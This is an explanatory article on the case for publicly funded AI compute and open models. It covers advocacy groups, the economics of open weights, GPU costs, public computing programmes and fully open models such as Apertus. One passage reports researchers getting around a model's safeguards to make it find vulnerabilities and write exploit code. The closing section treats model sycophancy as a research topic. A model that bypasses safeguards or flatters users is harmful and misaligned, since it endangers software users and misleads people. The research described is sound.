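# Public AI: the case for publicly funded compute and open models

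## What is public AI, and who is calling for it?

Public AI is a proposal that governments and other public bodies should fund and run some of the computing power, data and models behind artificial intelligence, and keep them open to everyone as lasting public goods. Advocates differ over how much of this infrastructure the state should own or control. Most want a public option, meaning a publicly provided service that people can choose instead of a private one, just as they can borrow a book from a library instead of buying it.

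Advocates of public AI object to how few companies own the technology. *Public AI as a Democratic Countermodel to Private Dominance*, published by the German foundation Bertelsmann Stiftung, names OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and DeepSeek among the developers of the most advanced systems, and says these firms also control the computing capacity, training data and cloud services that the systems depend on. A university or start-up that cannot build its own data centre has to rent space in someone else's. Sanders, Schneier and Eisen (2024) write in *How public AI can strengthen democracy* that three companies hold two-thirds of the world cloud market.

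### The basic terms

Compute means the specialised chips used to train and run AI models, and the data centres that house and connect them. It is too expensive for most institutions. In 2024 Elon Musk's AI company, xAI, built a cluster of 100,000 Nvidia chips to train its model Grok, and expanded it to 200,000 by the end of the year. A white paper from the Bertelsmann Stiftung (2025) puts the cluster's cost at several billion dollars.

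Training adjusts the billions of numbers inside a model until its predictions fit the data. The learned numbers are called weights, and anyone with a copy of them and enough compute can run the model. At this stage the model is a base model, which continues whatever text it receives but has not learned to hold a conversation or refuse a request. Post-training teaches it to do both, using smaller and more carefully chosen data, such as people's judgements of which of two answers is better. Inference means running the trained model to get answers. It uses compute every time someone asks a question, so somebody has to keep paying as long as the model has users.

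Most of the best-known models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, are closed, meaning the company keeps the code and data private (*US crackdown on top AI fuels open-source surge*, Digital Journal, 2026). An open-weight model is one whose weights anyone can download. Meta and DeepSeek have both released open-weight models, but neither has been fully transparent about its training data. A fully open model comes with its weights, its training code, and either its training data or enough detail to rebuild it. The Allen Institute for AI, an American nonprofit, and the Barcelona Supercomputing Center work to this standard. Most people cannot use even a fully open model unless someone runs it for them, and *If open source is to win, it must go public* (Tan, Vincent and colleagues, 2025) calls weights on their own "inert".

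### Where the idea came from

In a June 2023 essay in *Foreign Policy*, the security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders called for a federal programme to build widely reusable AI models under political oversight. Schneier also posted the essay on his blog as *On the Need for an AI Public Option*. A single training run for a competitive language model then cost upward of $100 million in compute, a sum they pointed out governments could also afford. They were content to leave chip-making and cloud data centres in private hands. They considered having Washington license or buy models from the big companies, which would be cheaper, but rejected this because the public could not see in detail how the models had been trained or control the training.

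The Public AI Network (2024) writes that, "to our knowledge", the two men coined the phrase "public AI". The demand is older than the phrase. *An Alternative to Regulation* (2023), an early academic case for public AI, cites a 2019 *New York Times* op-ed in which Gansky and colleagues called for a public research consortium.

The Network began in the same summer as the *Foreign Policy* essay. Joshua Tan of the research group Metagov, Nick Garcia of the advocacy group Public Knowledge and SJ Klein of the Concordance Project had each been working on the idea separately. They started talking about it at DWeb Camp, a conference that the Internet Archive holds in California. According to *Two Years of Public AI* (2025), an account by Aspen Digital, one of the Network's partner organisations, the founders laid the groundwork for a white paper later that summer, the Rockefeller Foundation supported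 the work from late 2023, and 79 people from more than 60 organisations came to the launch at the Library of Congress in August 2024. By October 2025 the Network had over 350 members. Aspen Digital found just over 20 references to the white paper in academic publications, policy papers and blog posts, which suggests that the movement was still small.

### The Public AI Network's white paper

The Network wanted a new term because, it argued, "responsible AI", "open source AI" and "democratic AI" do not specify who controls development or who benefits. Companies had also begun to use these labels for their own ends. The Network's definition therefore sets three requirements, all of which a project must meet.

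- **Public access.** Everyone can use the essential capabilities of AI, free or at cost. Publishing code may not achieve this, because language, location and money also keep people out.
- **Public accountability.** The public has ultimate control, from planning through to monitoring. A regulator could exercise that control, or a public institution could do the development itself; the Network also mentions citizens' assemblies and data trusts. Accountability can mean leaving a feature out, for instance one that would make disinformation campaigns easier.
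- **Permanent public goods.** The funding and legal form of a project keep it running and stop private owners from fencing it off later. The Network's warning examples are Twitter and Reddit, where users spent years building what looked like a commons before the owners began to close it.

A public AI system can meet the permanence requirement without state ownership. The Network calls public ownership the simple solution of the past and accepts that it may not be feasible everywhere. Philanthropists or public-private partnerships could pay the initial costs, as long as they gain no power to enclose the result. For running costs, the Network suggests transparent usage fees set little above cost, with subsidies for groups that could not otherwise afford the service.

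It then asks for three kinds of public investment. The first is in the separate layers developers use to build AI systems: compute, datasets, models and shared technical standards. A start-up could build its own product on public compute and a public dataset. The second is in public utilities that run the whole chain, from the data centre to the service a citizen uses, and compete with companies such as OpenAI for users. The Network models these on the BBC and the US Postal Service. It expects the utilities to cost much less once the public layers exist, and to earn some revenue. The third is in things the market neglects, such as an AI tutor or free medical advice.

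In 2024, much of this had been proposed but not built. The Network's own chart of the field listed examples of public compute and public models, but said "None, yet" for public AI utilities, public datasets of expert knowledge and a public medical service.

### Mozilla's report

Mozilla, the nonprofit-owned maker of the Firefox browser, brought the idea to a wider audience on 30 September 2024 with a report by Nik Marda, Jasmine Sun and Mark Surman. Marda was chief of staff of the technology division in the White House science office until late 2023. The page that introduces the report, the Mozilla Foundation's *Public AI*, begins by arguing that a market on its own will favour a narrow set of profitable applications, while work such as detecting illegal mines or delivering medicine to people's homes gets less money than its value to society would justify.

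Mozilla's definition also has three parts. Public goods are open, shared resources at every level of AI development, from compute and data to finished tools. Public orientation means putting people and communities at the centre, especially those the market serves worst. Public use means prioritising applications in the public interest, including some that Mozilla thinks are unsuitable for private development.

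Mozilla wants lawmakers to fund open AI infrastructure and research, take antitrust action, offer financial incentives for public AI and protect workers throughout the industry, according to Tech Brew's *Mozilla wants to start a conversation about who controls AI* (2024). It also wants governments to favour public AI when they buy software, according to The Decoder's *Mozilla wants to build an AI ecosystem that serves the public good*. In a later submission to the White House, Mozilla backed the National AI Research Resource, a scheme to give researchers computing power, and urged federal, state and local governments to use open-source models in their own work. It asks developers for open models and tools good enough to compete with private ones.

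Mozilla also made its own promises in *Creating a public counterpoint for AI* (2024). It said it would expand Common Voice, its collection of voice recordings in many languages, so that developers could train models on more than the few languages companies cover well. It would invest in open-source AI through its company Mozilla.ai, its venture fund and its Builders programme, which supports tools such as llamafile that let people run models on their own machines. It would also keep making grants to open-source projects and pay for research on the effects of public AI. These commitments are modest compared with the "whole parallel AI ecosystem" that Mozilla calls for in the same announcement.

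That ecosystem would exist alongside private AI rather than replace it. Mozilla compares it to buses that share the road with cars and national postal services that deliver alongside private couriers. It says private companies often push the frontier of what is possible, and it expects public alternatives to spread the benefits and pressure the companies to behave better. The Network takes a similar position, as it wants utilities that compete with private companies for the same customers.

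They disagree about the role of government. According to the Bertelsmann Stiftung's summary, Mozilla lists three ways public AI could go wrong: builders might produce open resources with no clear public purpose, the money might run out, or the projects might come to depend too heavily on governments and public funds. Mozilla wants an ecosystem in which neither technology companies nor national governments can decide AI's future alone. The Bertelsmann reviewers object that Mozilla offers no concrete plan for ending today's dependence on big companies. The objection is fair, because the most obvious source of enough money to replace those companies' compute is the state, which Mozilla wants to keep at a distance.

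### One model under two definitions

Suppose a nonprofit trains a fully open model with donors' money and publishes the weights, code and data under a free licence. No public body has any say in what the nonprofit does. Neither organisation has ruled on this case, but their definitions suggest the following answers.

| Requirement | Does the nonprofit's model meet it? |
|---|---|
| Network: public access | Partly. Anyone can download it, but most people need a free or at-cost service that runs it |
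| Network: public accountability | No. The nonprofit's board decides everything |
| Network: permanent public goods | Partly. Copies stay in circulation, but nobody has secured money for upkeep or a successor |
| Mozilla: public goods | Yes |
| Mozilla: public orientation | Only if the nonprofit designs it around people whom the market neglects |
| Mozilla: public use | Only if someone puts it to work in the public interest |

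Neither the Network nor Mozilla objects to the model's lack of state money, since the Network accepts philanthropy and Mozilla worries about too much government funding. The model fails the Network's test because it is not under public control. Mozilla has no such test and counts nonprofit laboratories as part of the movement. The Decoder reports that Mozilla's estimate of more than $850 million for "public AI labs" over five years includes the Allen Institute for AI.

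Schneier and Nathan Sanders had already taken the stricter view in 2023. They praised the open models that nonprofits and universities had made, but said these were "not a substitute for a public option", because donors lose interest, leaders change and the public has no vote in either case. Their example was OpenAI, which began as a nonprofit. The argument is stronger against relying on a nonprofit's future models than on open models it has already released, since people who have copies can keep using them whatever the board decides.

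The Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, an American university policy group, uses a still stricter definition. It wants the public to fund, own and operate AI infrastructure, and it wants private AI companies regulated like utilities. The nonprofit's model would fail every part of this definition. The Bertelsmann Stiftung tries to accommodate all of these positions with a "gradient of publicness", which grades a system by how open it is, whether it serves public purposes and whether the public controls it. A system that is open and serves some public purpose is weakly public, but infrastructure must be under public control to be fully public. The nonprofit's model is therefore weakly public if, say, schools or hospitals use it, and otherwise only open. A gradient describes real projects better than a yes-or-no definition because nearly all of them depend on private chips or data centres somewhere.

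### The campaign since 2025

Advocates now have a well-funded organisation, Current AI, a nonprofit launched at France's AI Action Summit in early 2025. Its chief executive, Ayah Bdeir, used to run Mozilla's AI strategy. The French government put in €100 million to start it, and the Ford and MacArthur foundations joined, along with the companies Google DeepMind and Salesforce. By July 2026 commitments had passed $400 million towards a target of $2.5 billion over five years, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*. Bdeir describes the goal as a free public alternative modelled on the World Wide Web, and says of the backers, "They're not investors, they're funders." That addresses the Network's worry about private capital and its need for a return, but leaves open who, apart from the funders, can hold Current AI to account.

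In the United States, the idea reached mainstream opinion pages in 2026. On 31 May, the columnist Ezra Klein published "We Have to Take the Future of A.I. Into Our Own Hands" in the *New York Times*. According to the AI-written summary in New Savanna's *A Public Agenda for AI* (2026), Klein complained that public debate had focused on preventing harm and neglected how AI could benefit the public, which he thought would take deliberate investment in data, financing and compute. In a hostile editorial, *The government has no business in AI* (2026), the Washington Examiner described his plan as a government-developed "public option" model.

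Days later Senator Bernie Sanders proposed in the same newspaper that the United States take 50% of the stock of AI companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI and place it in a sovereign wealth fund, a state-owned investment fund. The government would gain votes and board seats that it could use to block harmful decisions, and the public would share in the profits. Nathan Sanders and Schneier (2026), in *Bernie Sanders' AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Plan Is Good*, shared both aims but disliked the method. They argued that a government that owns half of a company has a reason to want its share price to rise, and therefore to weaken regulation and suppress competition. They pointed to Norway, whose wealth fund holds large stakes in oil companies. In their view, the fund has not made those companies greener, and dependence on oil has held back the government's own climate policy.

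They would use a separate policy for each aim. Taxes, such as Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed excise on the energy that data centres use, would share out the wealth. To steer AI, federal or state governments would develop and run models under democratic control as an "AI Public Option", and private companies would have to match or beat them to win business. Their working example is Apertus, a language model built by Swiss public institutions. They also warn against confusing public AI with "sovereign AI", the idea that each country needs its own AI infrastructure, because a government can spend heavily on domestic data centres and still leave control with the companies that supply them.

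In that June article, Schneier and Sanders said they did not want to seize corporate AI as a public asset. By 23 August, however, they had argued in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* (Schneier and Sanders, 2026) for a public takeover if investors abandon the two companies. In *Who Decides What Public Money Builds*, the European advocates Cominassi and Bani call for French and Italian voters to decide in the 2027 elections who pays for AI, who controls it and what it is for.

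## Why do advocates say that open models are not enough?

The Public AI Network does not count a model as public just because anyone can download it. Tan, Vincent and colleagues (2026) explain why in *Position: If open source is to win, it must go public*, which they first released in July 2025 and revised for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning. The paper is advocacy, since Joshua Tan co-founded the Network and also lists Current AI as an affiliation. But some of his co-authors have built open models with public money, so they know the difficulties first-hand.

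### Free to copy, expensive to run

People can copy and run ordinary open-source software for almost nothing. Someone who downloads the Linux operating system can use it on an old laptop, fix a fault and send the fix back to the project. Tan and colleagues argue that this cycle breaks down with large AI models. The download is still free, but the user needs specialised chips to run the model, data and expertise to adapt it, and money to maintain it. Smaller models run on home computers, but without the updates, connected tools and guaranteed uptime of a company's hosted service. Tan and colleagues conclude that open source alone will not open up AI as it did earlier software, and that public institutions have to supply what is missing.

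Advocates explain this using the economic concept of a public good, which is non-rival, meaning that one person's use leaves just as much for everyone else, and non-excludable, meaning that nobody can keep a person from using it. A published theorem meets both conditions, and a set of freely released weights nearly does, because a million people can hold copies at once. The model's answers meet neither condition, because a chip working on one person's question cannot serve another at the same moment, and the chip's owner can turn people away. Tan and colleagues therefore describe frontier models as impure public goods, which meet the two conditions only in part because people need something private and costly to benefit from them.

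Advocates' classic example is a lighthouse that shipowners pay for through "light dues". They write that AI might end up with a similar arrangement, and that it would then matter a great deal who collected the dues. They think a library is a closer match. In their example, all the books are free to read and copy, but the catalogue has grown so large that nobody can find a book without hiring a private guide. The books remain a public good, but only people who can pay the guide benefit from them.

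### What one model costs to run

A language model's weights are made up of numbers called parameters. If a model has 70 billion parameters and each takes two bytes, the weights fill 140 gigabytes of memory. Nvidia's H100, a common data-centre chip, has 80 gigabytes, so the model needs at least two H100s. Two leave 20 gigabytes for the text the model is working on.

An H100 rented for $2.95 an hour on 28 November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *B200 Implied GPU Rental Price Rises 4.7% as B300 Falls 5.7%* (2026). At that price, two chips cost about $4,300 for a 730-hour month, but the bill depends heavily on where the customer rents. The table adds the October prices in EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) and a low and a high July price that a consultancy collected in IntuitionLabs' *Data Center GPU Pricing 2026* (2026).

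| Price for an H100 | Per chip-hour | Two chips for a month |
|---|---|---|
| Cheapest marketplace offer, July 2026 | $1.38 | $2,015 |
| Index of actual transactions, October 2026 | $2.74 | $4,000 |
| Implied market price, 28 November 2026 | $2.95 | $4,307 |
| Median advertised price, October 2026 | $3.53 | $5,154 |
| Google Cloud list price, July 2026 | $11.06 | $16,148 |

Google's price is a share of the rent for an eight-chip machine, so a customer who needs only two chips may pay more than the last row suggests. The Information's *Nvidia Chip Demand Tested by Unsold Servers, Falling Rental Rates* describes a sudden glut of Nvidia servers in late November, so prices may soon drop.

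A university department could afford $4,300 a month, but most individuals could not. The cost rises in proportion to the model's size, so a model with a trillion parameters, stored in the same way, would need 2,000 gigabytes of memory and at least 25 chips, at about $54,000 a month. The rent is the same whether the chips serve one person or sit idle, so the cost per user falls sharply when many people share them. That is a good argument for a shared service, though a company can run one as well as a public body can.

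Developers who use open models have trouble running them as well as paying for compute. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) includes a survey of about 1,400 developers, of whom 79% used open models and 71% closed ones. Yet open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production, where real customers depend on them. When asked about problems, 27% of the developers named the cost of infrastructure, 24% maintenance and updates, and 23% the complexity of deployment. Only 17% said the models performed too poorly. Developers who had given up on open models complained more about day-to-day operation than those who still used them, but no more about cost. These results support the view that open models need to be maintained as well as published, and suggest that a service that runs the model would help many teams more than a grant for compute.

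### What the download leaves out

Post-training depends on knowing how people use a model and which of its answers they reject. A company that runs its own chatbot collects this information in one place and can use it to improve the next version. When dozens of separate hosts run an open model, each keeps its own records, and the model's makers may see none of them. Tan and colleagues think this gives closed laboratories an advantage that grows over time.

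Advocates give the example of coding agents, programs such as Anthropic's Claude Code that write and test software on a user's instructions. Many volunteers on open-source projects now use them. The cheapest way to get a top model is usually a company subscription, which ties the user to the company's own program. That program can record the user's corrections, preferences and way of solving problems, which are valuable for training. Developers can use open alternatives such as OpenCode, but connecting one to a leading model means paying by usage, at several times the subscription price. Volunteers who think they are contributing to a commons may therefore be helping a company train its private product.

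Most open releases also leave out information needed to rebuild or check the model. The Open Source Initiative, the nonprofit that maintains the standard definition of open-source software, has a separate definition for AI that asks developers to describe their training data in detail. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found that none included such a description. The Initiative also cautions in *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* (2026) that a licence it approves does not make a model open source. Half of the ten most-used models in an earlier edition of Mozilla's report carry such a licence.

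Mozilla's count covers the prominent releases and is little evidence of how open a model can be. In the same report, Mozilla's technology chief, Raffi Krikorian, praises a Swiss public consortium for releasing its model's weights, data and training code.

The missing data also matters for safety. Tan and colleagues point out that developers make important safety decisions when they choose the training data, long before they release the weights. An outside researcher who has only the weights can observe how the model behaves but often cannot find out why or check the developer's claims about it. Tan and colleagues also concede that open models are often less safe than closed ones, because volunteers and underfunded groups cannot keep up the testing and monitoring that safety requires.

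### The four principles

Tan and colleagues want open models to sit inside a system that follows four principles.

- Public support: governments fund the running of models, their post-training and their data, as well as the initial training.
- Public access: everyone, including researchers without money and communities outside the big technology companies, can use, adapt and build competitive models.
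- Public accountability: institutions that answer to the public host and maintain the models. The 2025 version called this principle public governance.
- Private commitments: companies promise openness, safety and community control, either voluntarily or because the law requires it.

The third principle is looser than the Network's 2024 definition. Tan and his co-authors count nonprofits and universities as institutions that answer to the public, whereas the Network wanted the public to have ultimate control. A nonprofit whose board decides everything could host a model under the third principle, and Tan and his co-authors do not explain how the public would hold that board to account.

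### Does the market already provide access?

Companies already offer advanced models cheaply or for free. Mozilla estimates that the price of using a model as good as GPT-4, OpenAI's leading system of 2023, fell about sixty-fold in 45 months. But Tan and colleagues argue that "access is not governance", because the companies can change the terms whenever they like. They cite reports that Meta would stop releasing its Llama models after the fourth generation and turn to closed ones, and note that the Chinese company Alibaba ended the free version of its coding tool, Qwen Code, in April 2026.

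This reply is right about control, but it does not distinguish hosted services from downloadable weights. A company can quickly shut off a hosted service, but it cannot take back weights that people have already downloaded. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that governments trying to restrict open weights face the same limit. Companies also sometimes become more open, and Krikorian reports that a major American laboratory returned to open weights in the summer of 2026.

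Hosted access proved fragile in June 2026. On 9 June Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 for general use and Claude Mythos 5, a version of the same model with fewer safeguards, for a small group of partners in cyber defence. Three days later the US government put export controls on both. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the order barred foreign nationals inside and outside the United States from using the models. The company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it suspended both models for everyone. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos 5 on 26 June. The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day.

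The government had imposed the restriction after learning that Amazon researchers could get around Fable 5's safeguards and make it identify software vulnerabilities. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit one. Anthropic then tested other models and found that several less capable ones, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot, could identify the same vulnerabilities. *Why Washington's AI Export Control Couldn't Hold* (Cody, 2026) concludes that the restriction was hard to sustain while people could get similar capabilities elsewhere. *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reports that the government also asked OpenAI to limit its new GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

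Customers around the world lost access without warning, as advocates of public AI say can happen. But the US government took it away, and Anthropic wanted to keep the service running. A public service under the same government would have been at least as exposed, because officials could have closed it without writing to a company. Users also know little about when the government might intervene again. The administration reportedly finished a framework for the most capable models in early August but did not publish it, according to the Center for American Progress, a left-leaning think tank. In October, *The Many Open Questions* (Conner, 2026) called the result a de facto licensing system and listed basic matters that remained unclear, including which models it covers.

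The June episode therefore supports spreading control more than it supports handing control to the state. A hospital that ran downloaded weights on its own chips would have been unaffected. A public service with computers in several countries, such as the small Public AI Inference Utility, could have kept running despite an order from any one government. Tan and colleagues mention plans for partnerships among many national bodies, which would offer similar protection if each could keep the models running when another withdrew.

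### Will open source catch up by itself?

Tan and colleagues accept that open models have made remarkable progress, but they argue against simply waiting for them to match closed ones, because private companies trained most of the strongest open models. As evidence, they cite downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing models. In May 2025, according to that year's version of the paper, Meta's Llama 3.1-8B had 6 million downloads a month. Pythia, from the nonprofit EleutherAI, had 900,000, and the Allen Institute's OLMo 2-7B had 29,000. By late January 2026, Llama's and Pythia's figures were unchanged, while OLMo 3-7B, a newer model in the same series, had reached 170,000. Llama's lead over OLMo had shrunk from about 200 to one to about 35 to one.

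Downloads are a rough measure of use because automated systems can fetch the same model repeatedly, and these figures are now old. More recent data from OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many different models, includes some different names but supports the same conclusion. Mozilla reports that eight of the ten most-used models there in August 2026 had open weights, and that Chinese developers built seven of those eight.

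LAION, a nonprofit that trains models on public supercomputers, is an exception. Its CLAP model, which links sounds to text descriptions, had 14 million monthly downloads in January 2026, more than twice as many as Llama. Tan and colleagues take this as proof that community projects can match companies when the public supplies the computers. It is good evidence for models of that kind, but CLAP is far smaller than a leading language model, so its success does not show that the same approach would work at a hundred or a thousand times the cost.

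The best open models now trail the closed ones by only a few months, but it is less clear who will pay for the next generation. Open models handle 20% of usage but earn 4% of revenue, according to the Open Source Initiative, so their makers need another reason to keep releasing them. The computer scientist Yoav Artzi calls open models "a lifeline for academic research", but he also observes in *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions* that Nvidia supports them for its own reasons. It benefits when many customers train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. A company that releases models for such reasons is likely to stop if its interests change.

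Tan and colleagues weaken their reply by adding that more public investment is "very unlikely to hurt". Public money spent on AI cannot be spent on anything else. Elsewhere they take a position that is easier to defend, saying they would redirect existing government spending on AI instead of taking funds from other priorities.

### Is commercial hosting enough?

People who cannot run an open model themselves can pay a company such as Hugging Face or Replicate to run it, often for very little. Tan and colleagues respond that these services are short-lived or can change their terms, and that public AI would support rather than replace them. The market can shift quickly. Mozilla records that in August 2026 the Chinese developer DeepSeek more than doubled its list price for the text its models produce, and the payments company Stripe agreed to buy OpenRouter.

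Even so, this is the advocates' weakest reply. If one host raises its price or drops an open model, another can offer the same weights, and many firms can afford to rent the hardware for a mid-sized model. The reply's examples also concern public support for building models rather than hosting them. One is France's Jean Zay supercomputer, on which researchers trained the multilingual model BLOOM.

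Commercial hosts have little reason to keep a model online if few customers want it, however useful those customers find it. A model for a small language may never earn enough to cover the cost of hosting it. A scientist repeating a two-year-old experiment needs the exact model version used in the original study, even though most customers have switched to newer ones. Public hosting could do the most good in these cases, and hosting only these models would cost much less than running a general service.

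### Is regulation the better tool?

Governments could also leave AI development to companies and regulate them through measures such as the European Union's AI Act. Tan and colleagues' most convincing reply is that regulation, though essential, does little to guarantee that people can get and use good models. Although a law can forbid harmful products, it cannot easily make a company build a product that it expects to lose money on. When ChatGPT performed poorly in Swedish, researchers in Sweden trained their own model, GPT-SW3.

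Regulation can still achieve part of what the four principles set out. A law could make developers disclose their training data or let independent auditors in, and the principle on private commitments allows for such legal requirements. Governments can also get the same result by attaching conditions to public funding. Tan and colleagues suggest requiring any developer who takes public funds to accept audits and keep old versions of its models available for inspection. They borrow a four-level scale from AVERI, a new institute for AI auditing. Level 1 means limited outside testing with restricted access, which is roughly what companies allow today, and Level 4 would be strict enough to support an international treaty. They believe public AI could make Level 3 or 4 normal. However, the conditions would bind only developers who wanted the money, and the richest laboratories need it least, so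 governments would still have to regulate them by law.

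## What has been built, and what can researchers do with it?

Governments already fund AI in several ways, and the way they choose affects how much control they get. *The Global Rise of Public AI* (Sitaraman and Parek, 2025) compared programmes in nine places, from Japan to the European Union, and found four approaches, which many governments combine.

- **Outsourced provision.** The government obtains compute and models from companies. The pilot of the US National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) passes donated resources on to researchers. Outsourcing is fast, but the state stays dependent on its suppliers and learns little about the technology.
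- **Networked collaboration.** The government pays, and universities and nonprofits make the technical decisions. New York State does this with Empire AI. The networks already exist, but they need large, lasting budgets to compete with companies for staff.
- **State-corporate fusion.** The state acts through companies it owns or influences. In the United Arab Emirates, members of the royal families invest in AI firms and also head government agencies that can shape the rules. Outsiders then struggle to tell whether a decision serves the public or the investor.
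- **Public options.** The government builds and runs the service itself. Japan's ABCI computing system is open to companies as well as public researchers. This approach costs the state the most money and requires the most skill.

### The American pilot

The National Science Foundation (NSF), the federal agency that funds basic research, launched the NAIRR pilot in January 2024. Researchers and teachers apply through a website for supercomputer time, cloud credits, datasets and access to trained models. NSF lists 13 other federal agencies and 28 outside organisations as partners. The Department of Energy offered time on its Summit supercomputer, and NASA offered datasets.

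Companies made the largest pledges with a published value. Nvidia promised $30 million in support, including $24 million of computing time on its own cloud platform, and Microsoft promised $20 million in cloud credits. OpenAI offered up to $1 million in credits for research on AI safety, evaluation and social effects. Anthropic gave ten climate change researchers access to its model Claude. Voltage Park, a cloud company, later added one million hours on Nvidia H100 chips, equal to running about 114 chips for a year. Those hours would cost around $3 million at the November 2026 rental price.

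By September 2026 the pilot had supported more than 800 research projects, according to NSF. *Strengthening America's AI Ecosystem* (Bruch, 2026) puts the total at about 900 research teams and educators. These figures show that many people wanted the resources, but not how much compute a typical project received or how many applicants received none.

The pilot was due to expire in January 2026 (Government Executive, 2026), but NSF kept it going and now wants to make it permanent. In September, NSF awarded $35 million over five years to the San Diego Supercomputer Center to set up an operations centre with a partner in Texas. The centre will run the website, train users and coordinate the organisations that supply the computers. The award comes to $7 million a year and does not pay for the computers themselves. A separate NSF programme will spend $100 million on regional computing hubs, starting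 with ten (Bennet, 2026, *NSF Launches $100M Program to Expand Regional AI Research Infrastructure*).

Congress has not yet given NAIRR a permanent basis in law. In 2026, a bipartisan group of senators reintroduced a bill to do so, MeriTalk reports. NSF's budget is also uncertain. *House Subcommittee Advances FY27 Budget for NSF* (FABBS, 2026) reports that NSF received $8.75 billion for 2026, and that for 2027 the president requested $4 billion and a House subcommittee proposed $7 billion. *Senate Science Funding Proposals Revealed* (McKenzie, 2026) reports that senators then proposed a modest increase. The deadline for a decision is 11 December. A cut as large as the president requested would make it hard for NSF to replace donated compute with its own.

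### Other public computers

California's CalCompute is still a plan, so researchers cannot apply to use it yet. SB 53, the state's AI safety law of September 2025, called for a consortium to design the public computing cluster and report to the legislature by 1 January 2027.

New York is further ahead. Empire AI's first machine has been running at the University at Buffalo since late 2024. Researchers at the consortium's member universities and institutes can apply to use it, but those at other colleges gain little from it. Sitaraman and Parek note that the state chose Buffalo for its plentiful hydropower and to spread the economic benefits beyond New York City.

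The UK's AI Research Resource runs on two main machines, Isambard-AI in Bristol and Dawn in Cambridge. Academics and small companies in the UK can apply for time through public calls. Researchers have used the machines to model the climate, study nuclear energy and medicine, and build AI models.

The European Union has the widest network. Its AI Factories combine public supercomputers with advice and training, and by October 2025 the EU had chosen 19 sites, some attached to machines that were already running. Start-ups, small companies and researchers in participating countries can apply. Two European model projects won 3 million chip-hours on the Italian supercomputer Leonardo in one competition, according to Unbabel's *EuroLLM and OpenEuroLLM Secure Supercomputing Power* (2025). In December 2025 OpenEuroLLM (2025) announced a further grant of more than 10 million chip-hours across four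 machines. That is enough to run 1,024 chips for over a year, and ten times Voltage Park's gift to NAIRR.

### Two fully open models

Researchers have already used public supercomputers to train models that are far more open than popular open-weight releases. Two Swiss universities, ETH Zurich and EPFL, released Apertus with the Swiss National Supercomputing Centre (CSCS) on 2 September 2025. They published its weights, architecture, training data and training recipes. According to Swisscom (2025), outsiders can inspect any part of the training process.

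Version 1.5 followed on 24 July 2026. The developers trained the smaller of the two existing models on another 4 trillion tokens (the word fragments that a model reads) and the larger on another 2 trillion. The new version accepts images, can reason before answering and works better with outside tools. According to CSCS (2026), the Canton of Ticino uses Apertus to translate sensitive government documents without sending them to a commercial provider, and a Basel newsroom uses it to search years of parliamentary transcripts. Liip reports that the project's community lead, Oleg Lavrovsky, knows of at least 70 outside deployments and more than 100 derivative versions. This is modest use, but the makers want others to build on the model, so derivatives matter more than user numbers.

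OpenEuroLLM, a research consortium co-funded by the EU, announced its first official model in early December 2026. *Prelude 9B* describes the model, which has about 9 billion parameters and was trained on roughly 10 trillion tokens with 1,024 chips of the Leonardo supercomputer. English, mathematics and computer code make up 80% of the training data, and the rest is in other, mostly European, languages. Prelude is a base model, and the consortium warns against using it as a chatbot without further training and safety work.

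| | Apertus 1.5 | Prelude 9B |
|---|---|---|
| Size | 8 billion and 70 billion parameters | 9 billion parameters |
| Weights | Yes | Yes |
| Training data | Yes | Yes for the main phase; data for the final phase still to come |
| Training code and settings | Yes | Yes, with logs of the run |
| Checkpoints (copies saved during training) | Promised for the weeks after release | Yes |
| Version that can converse | Yes | Promised within weeks |
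| Licence | Apache 2.0, which allows commercial use | Apache 2.0 |

The missing Prelude data is from the final phase of training, in which the model learns in smaller and smaller steps. OpenEuroLLM planned this phase as the last 20% of the run. Until that data is available, Prelude does not quite meet its own description as open "end to end".

### Using a model without owning the chips

CSCS has started a service that runs Apertus 1.5 for Swiss academics. Everyone else can use the Public AI Inference Utility, a nonprofit that Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026) calls the official international deployer of Apertus. It offers a chat website for ordinary users and a developer platform that lets other programs send requests to the model.

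The utility's partners run copies of the model on their clusters, and software sends each request to a cluster with room for it, in any country. This means the utility does not need a large data centre of its own. At its launch in September 2025, the utility said that national institutions and companies had donated the clusters, and that it hoped governments would pay for them in the long run. It can survive losing one partner, but it has no computers to fall back on if donors in general lose interest.

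Many safety researchers want to study a model's activations, the intermediate numbers it computes as text passes through its layers, but a chat service shows them only what the model writes. The National Deep Inference Fabric, which Northeastern University built with a $9 million NSF grant, lets them study activations remotely. It hosts large open-weight models on a public supercomputer. An early one was a 405-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 3.1, which needs at least eleven H100 chips just to hold its weights.

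A researcher who uses the Fabric writes a short program on a laptop. The program specifies a layer of the model and what to do there, such as save the activations, set some of them to zero or replace them with activations from a different prompt. The researcher's software sends these instructions to the server, which runs the model, makes the changes partway through the computation and sends back the results. If a model answers a question correctly, but answers it wrong when the researcher replaces the activations in layer 40, then something in that layer affects the answer. The researcher could not have learned this from the text alone. Many people can share one hosted copy because each person's changes apply only to that person's request.

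### Tracing a behaviour through training

Suppose a doctoral student wants to know how language models learn sycophancy, the tendency to agree with whatever opinion a user expresses. She could study a company's model through its API (which lets her programs send it prompts), an open-weight model, or a fully open model with checkpoints.

A researcher with API access to a company's model can write a thousand prompts in which a user states a false belief and count how often the model agrees. The count measures how sycophantic the finished product is, and she can compare it with the company's other products. She cannot look inside the model or test half-trained versions of it. If the company retires the model, nobody can repeat her experiment.

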